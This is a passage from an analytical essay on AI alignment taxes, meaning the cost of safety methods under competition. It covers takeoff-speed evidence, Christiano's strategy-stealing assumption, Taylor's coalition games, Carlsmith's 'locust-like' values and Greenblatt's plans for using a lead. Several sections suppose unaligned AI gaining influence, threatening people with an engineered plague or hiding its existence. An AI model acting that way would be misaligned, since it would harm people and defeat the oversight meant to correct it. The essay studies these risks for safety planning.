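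OpenAI's perplexity figures, which show how well its models predict text, are similarly disputed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR. Prediction error on code that OpenAI had kept out of training fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's Pachocki expects that a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

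Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the sudden improvement has a more ordinary cause, which is that OpenAI finally solved a two-year problem with scaling up the first stage of training and could then apply two years of human research and a lot of spare computing power at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test data. The measure also misses a great deal, as Kaplan objected. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same prediction error, although their capability scores were 127 and 149.

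AI also remains much weaker at some parts of research than at others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update on model capabilities found continued exponential progress on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If choosing what to study is the hard part of research, it could hold back a takeoff even after AI does nearly all the programming.

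On balance, this evidence weakly favours a takeoff of months or a few years over one of several decades. It is weak because it comes mostly from two companies and measures the pace of AI research, which could double without a takeoff following. It also doesn't show whether one project would win outright or several developers would stay close together. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, though, the growth gap in the example would leave careful developers less than one percentage point of market share to lose before AI takes over AI research. They could still lose the lead if a safety method delayed every new model by three months.

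## If the premises hold, is a costly method therefore not a solution?

If all five premises hold for an alignment method, the most influential AI will eventually lack it, and the argument concludes that the method is not a solution to the alignment problem. This reasoning could rule out nearly every method. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, puts alignment taxes on a scale from 0 percent, where developers give up nothing by making AI safe, to 100 percent, where they can build unsafe AI but have no way to build a safe version. More precisely, at 100 percent an unsafe AI could think of and carry out some plans that a safe one couldn't, even with extra time, money and computing power. Byrnes regards a tax of zero as unrealistic, partly because a system that involves people in its decisions is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. He still wants the tax to be as small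 as possible, and treats getting everyone to accept it as a separate, non-technical problem.

Byrnes and Leike measure the tax on different scales. For Leike, a method that doubles the computing a model needs has a 100 percent tax. On Byrnes's scale, the same method's tax would be well below 100 percent, because a developer who paid for the extra computing could still get the work done.

The alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar similarly distinguishes a solution that needs much more computing from an unsolved problem. He counts alignment as unsolved if nobody could build a safe, broadly superhuman AI with any realistic amount of computing, or if doing so would take between a hundred and 10²⁵ times as much as building an unsafe one. If the extra computing, or alignment tax, is between 1 percent and a hundredfold, and several developers go on competing, the tax becomes the main worry. He thinks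 nobody needs to worry about a tax below a thousandth of a percent. The tax also stops mattering if the leading group's lead is longer than the delay the tax would cause, and the group uses that lead to end the period of danger.

By this classification, if no safe method existed, discovering one that needed ten times the computing would be enormous progress, even though it would fail any test of competitiveness. Similarly, a law can put a safe car on the road even if it costs twice as much as an ordinary one, but not if nobody knows how to build it.

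### A goal for research or a verdict on a method?

Christiano wants the share of resources spent on alignment to shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful. He defends this strict standard partly because coordination is difficult and partly because people are bad at judging costs in advance. If a proposal forbids an AI to use some technique, anyone can see that the AI will lose to systems that use it, but nobody can say by how much, because that depends on how useful the technique turns out to be. A researcher can easily conclude, wrongly, that the cost will probably be bearable. It is much easier to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive at all.

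Christiano also worries about methods that stop working as AI improves. Researchers would have to keep repairing them, and whenever the repairs fell behind, developers would have to choose between waiting and going ahead without protection. He accepts that this would be tolerable if the repairs took little effort compared with making AI more capable, but he expects people to be too optimistic about that as well. He wants anyone who thinks alignment will become easy with more computing power to explain how the extra power would help. A precise enough explanation would itself be a proposal that works for more powerful systems.

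These are good reasons to look for a method with no lasting cost, but weaker reasons to reject an existing method, because its developer can measure what it costs, as OpenAI could with InstructGPT. Uncertainty can also favour a method, since a tax that nobody can estimate may turn out to be small. Christiano's worry is stronger when the tax depends on the system. For example, it is hard to predict from the cost of human review with today's agents what review will cost with agents that work twenty times as fast.

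Christiano presents the standard as a goal for research. He called it very demanding, but he saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting it and thought researchers had a significant chance of meeting it or coming close. If they couldn't, he expected that learning why would guide less ambitious research and help people prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. Using the standard to reject every method that falls short would rule out those less ambitious approaches.

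Even as a goal, the standard can lead researchers to choose the wrong line of research. Suppose one line has a 10 percent chance of producing a method with no tax, and another has a 90 percent chance of producing a method with a 10 percent tax. If there is a 50 percent chance that developers would go on accepting that tax, the second line has a 45 percent chance of producing a method that stays in use, compared with 10 percent for the first. If the chance of acceptance is only 5 percent, the second line's chance falls to 4.5 percent, and the first line is the better choice. The choice therefore depends on *T*\*, the highest tax that developers will continue to accept, which the strict standard ignores.

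### What a competitive method would achieve

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a more positive reason to want competitive methods. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans might hope to decide how at least 99 percent of all resources are used in the long run, and they could expect to if, for every plan the unaligned AI might use to gain influence, a group of humans with equal resources had a plan that worked just as well. This condition is the strategy-stealing assumption. For instance, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its owners. Christiano wants people to gain flexible influence, which they can put to any use later, because they don't yet know what they will want.

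The mathematics behind this comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her games, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed total. The result may depend on facts nobody knows, but the rules treat all players alike. Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, and knows how the others choose their actions, it can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total.

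With 99 humans and one unaligned AI, *k* is 100 and the proof is short. Each human chooses an action independently, using the same probabilities as the AI. All 100 players then behave the same way under rules that treat them alike, so each can expect 1/100 of the total, and the humans together can expect 99/100. The humans don't need a shared secret, so this works even if the AI is good at spying on them.

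The guarantee is weaker for a small majority. A coalition with 60 percent of the players is guaranteed only half of the total, because 60 percent is less than two thirds, the next fraction the theorem covers. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half, so a better proof couldn't raise the guarantee.

A minority has no guarantee of keeping its share. In one of Taylor's games, only players who pick the most popular option receive anything. The majority can agree on a random option and leave everyone else to guess. With 100 options, the minority can expect at most 1 percent of the total, even if it makes up 49 percent of the players. Careful developers would therefore be in a much weaker position if they waited until they were a minority before trying to hold their share.

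Real competition differs from these games in several ways. A war can destroy part of what the players are dividing. Players also start from different positions, and Taylor notes that it isn't obvious how to adapt one player's plan to another's position. Finally, the humans have to know what the AI is doing. They needn't wait for it to move and then copy it, since the assumption requires only that they have an equally good plan. But if the best plan is to strike first, and the AI has kept its existence secret, the humans won't know there is anyone to strike.

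If the assumption is roughly right, a competitive method lets its users keep their market share. Careful developers who start with 90 percent can expect to stay near 90 percent, whereas the constant safety cost in the earlier example reduced them to 79 percent after twenty years. The other tenth would still be unaligned. If its owners could use only their own resources, humanity would lose about a tenth of what it might have had. But if that tenth was enough to kill everyone, the careful developers' larger share would not protect anyone.

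### When copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he thinks the most important is a failure to solve alignment. If every smart AI tries to fill the universe with paperclips, building one is a good plan only for someone who wants paperclips. An alignment tax is a milder case, in which people can follow the same plan as the unaligned AI, but only with a weaker or more expensive system.

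Several other failures could happen even if alignment cost nothing. People need food, air and a habitable planet, so an unaligned AI could threaten them, for example with an engineered plague, and they might have no equivalent threat. A group that doesn't care whether the world survives can take risks that others won't. For example, such a group with 1 percent of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. Simple aims may be easier to spread by persuasion than complicated ones, and AI systems with simple aims may also combine into one coalition more easily.

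People also want to live well, so they don't put everything they have into gaining influence. If the unaligned AI devotes all of its 1 percent to this and humans devote a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI has about 9 percent of the resources spent on gaining influence. Christiano thinks this would be a one-time advantage, and that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savings.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to work with, as long as researchers examine each possible failure on his list. Some readers of the list conclude that the assumption is close to useless. Either way, the list is a problem for anyone who treats competitiveness as the test of a solution, because even an alignment method with no cost would not address most of the failures on it.

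Christiano also points out that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm without matching what the minority does. This helps costly methods as well as free ones. At the growth gap in the earlier example, careful developers who began with 99 percent of the market would take about 108 years to fall to half. If they got governments to impose the method on everyone before then, the gap would close.

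Two readers of Carlsmith's essay on solving the alignment problem doubt that safe AI would be much use without such control. One says that people, or a safe superintelligence, would have to take charge of all development to stop somebody else from building an unsafe superintelligence. The other argues that when competitors can increase their own intelligence and hide what they are doing, "the most vicious player wins" unless the others take drastic measures. Both objections apply to free methods too, because a vicious person could use a free alignment method to build an AI that faithfully carried out his plans. If solving the problem means making sure that nobody ever uses AI to seize or destroy the world, no alignment method solves it alone, whatever it costs.

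### Can goodness compete?

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith asks whether good values might lose even if researchers removed the technical alignment tax completely. He accepts that human workers will lose to machines, but he separates work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, and the parents' care for their children directs it. AI could likewise do all the work on behalf of human values, so those values could survive the loss of human jobs.

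But values can have a tax of their own. An AI that refuses to lie or steal may be doing exactly what its owners want and still lose to an AI that lies and steals. Carlsmith thinks this second kind of tax is the clearest way to understand Kulveit and colleagues' fear that people could lose their influence even if alignment worked.

Carlsmith then distinguishes two ways of losing, which he thinks people often confuse. One is a race that leaves every side worse off, such as an arms race in which both sides build more weapons than they want. Civilisations racing to settle the universe might likewise burn resources that all of them would have preferred to keep. An agreement can stop this kind of race. It may be hard to reach and enforce, but everyone involved wants the result, and Carlsmith is optimistic that people can avoid many such races.

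An agreement does not help against an opponent that likes the race. Carlsmith's example is an opponent with values he calls "locust-like", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose a civilisation could travel to the next galaxy 1 percent faster by burning up the whole of its current one. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would gladly join a treaty against burning galaxies. Agents with locust-like values lose nothing they care about by burning one, so nobody can offer them a better deal. Even a 1 percent advantage matters, because over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, it means arriving about ten million years earlier.

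One reader of the talk replied that locusts might not be so dangerous, because defence in space is probably easier than attack. Galaxies are far apart, so whoever reaches one first could protect it with a small part of its resources unless an attacker sent far more. The reader puts the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 percent, and so estimates that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average.

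These numbers are little more than intuition, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people talk about war in space. The same reader also mentions a serious exception. A group with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Strong defences wouldn't help against that, and they would also protect whoever arrived first, which could be the locusts if both sides set out at the same time.

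The remaining option is to restrain the competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create agents with such values or by limiting their growth and weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening because an authority strong enough to do it could become a tyranny or end learning and experiment. Restraint might also fail, because any agent that began to value growth for its own sake would gain an advantage, so the problem could keep coming back. He also isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint.

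Today's developers are mostly in the kind of race that an agreement can fix. Like companies A and B in the payoff table, they would do better if all of them used a safety method than if none did, so they have a reason to want a rule that binds everyone. A less costly method makes such a rule easier to agree on, and a method with no cost might make it unnecessary. A developer who would welcome unaligned AI is more like a locust. It won't adopt an alignment method however low the cost, so reducing the cost won't stop it.

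### Costly methods as temporary tools

Selection determines which methods last, but a method may do most of its good before selection removes it. It can also make the first AI system more likely to be safe even if developers who use it usually lose the race. In the race from the discussion of takeoff, a careful and a careless developer would be equally likely to finish first, but a safety method delays the careful one by 30 days. Suppose that AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe if built with the method and a 20 percent chance if built without it. If neither developer uses the method, the first system has a 20 percent chance of being safe. If the careful developer uses it and the finishing dates are spread over a year, that developer wins only 42 percent of the time, but the chance of a safe first system rises to 45 percent. If the dates are spread over only 60 days, the careful developer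 wins one race in eight, and the chance is still 27.5 percent.

The result depends on how careful the developer would be without the method. If its AI would still have a 40 percent chance of being safe, the first system would be safe 30 percent of the time without the method. In the 60-day race, using the method would then do slightly more harm than good, because the careless rival would win too often.

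How much a temporary method can slow its users down depends on how much time they can get. Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible plans by available time in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses up its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D assumes almost no support, so a small team inside a company does what it can with a little computing power.

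If a developer's computing grows fourfold a year, the lead of two to nine months in Plan C would let it use 1.3 to 2.8 times as much computing, and the lead of one to three years in Plan B would let it use 4 to 64 times as much. Hebbar associates the alignment tax with a range from 1 percent extra to a hundredfold. A developer could therefore cover most of that range under Plan B, but only the lower end under Plan C. These are upper limits because they assume that the developer uses its whole lead on one method and that the method needs only computing.

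A developer with a limited lead also has to decide when to use it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing when AI has become just capable enough for people to hand over their work to it. An alternative is to pause earlier, at the point where developers might be unable to control anything smarter. Waiting is dangerous if the available controls fail before the handover. But for a company in the position of Plan C, the roadmap judges that total risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger early on and keeps more of its lead for making the handover safe. With a six-month lead, for example, four months of early precautions would leave only two for the handover. Whether a method is worth its tax could therefore depend on when the developer uses it, even if the tax stays the same.

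Costly methods can also help people find cheaper ones. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* discusses intermediate achievements that could make alignment feasible, including a global pause, AI systems that do alignment research, and better ways of seeing what happens inside a model. As Leike noted, AI systems that do such research can bear a much higher tax than a commercial product. Experience with a method can also lower its cost, as it did with InstructGPT. OpenAI would have missed that saving if it had dismissed the method as too slow.

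This works only if the assistance speeds up alignment research at least as much as it speeds up everything else. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI and a cheap way of aligning it are both two years away. If AI assistants triple the speed of capabilities research but only double the speed of alignment research, dangerous AI arrives after eight months and the alignment method after twelve, so the developer would have done better without the assistants. It could try to use them only for alignment research, but competitors who used theirs for everything would then move ahead.

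### Temporary measures need an exit

The main objection to temporary measures is that they run out. If careful developers use up a two-year lead without finding a less costly method or reaching an enforceable agreement, they face the same choice as before, perhaps with more rivals. And if the measures only make a disaster unlikely, the total risk grows the longer they have to last. A 2 percent chance each year that someone releases an AI the measures can't contain becomes 18 percent over ten years and 64 percent over fifty.

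One option is to use the time to develop a method whose tax is small enough to survive without enforcement. Christiano's strict standard makes most sense when applied to this method, which has to last, and the methods people use in the meantime needn't meet it. Another option is an agreement that raises *T*\* for everyone, so that a moderate tax no longer puts its users at a disadvantage. The agreement would have to remain enforceable as the technology spread, or it would be only another temporary measure.

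A third possibility is to build AI that is trustworthy and able enough to take over alignment research from people. It could then do the research much faster than they can. But it would have to align its successors while rivals built theirs without making that effort, so it would face the same competition as its makers. They would be betting that it could find a method that put its users at little disadvantage, or arrange an agreement, before it lost its lead.

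An exit has to be more than a date when the precautions stop. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, for example, would let the company end a delay once it no longer believed it had a significant lead, even if it had not resolved the danger that prompted the delay.
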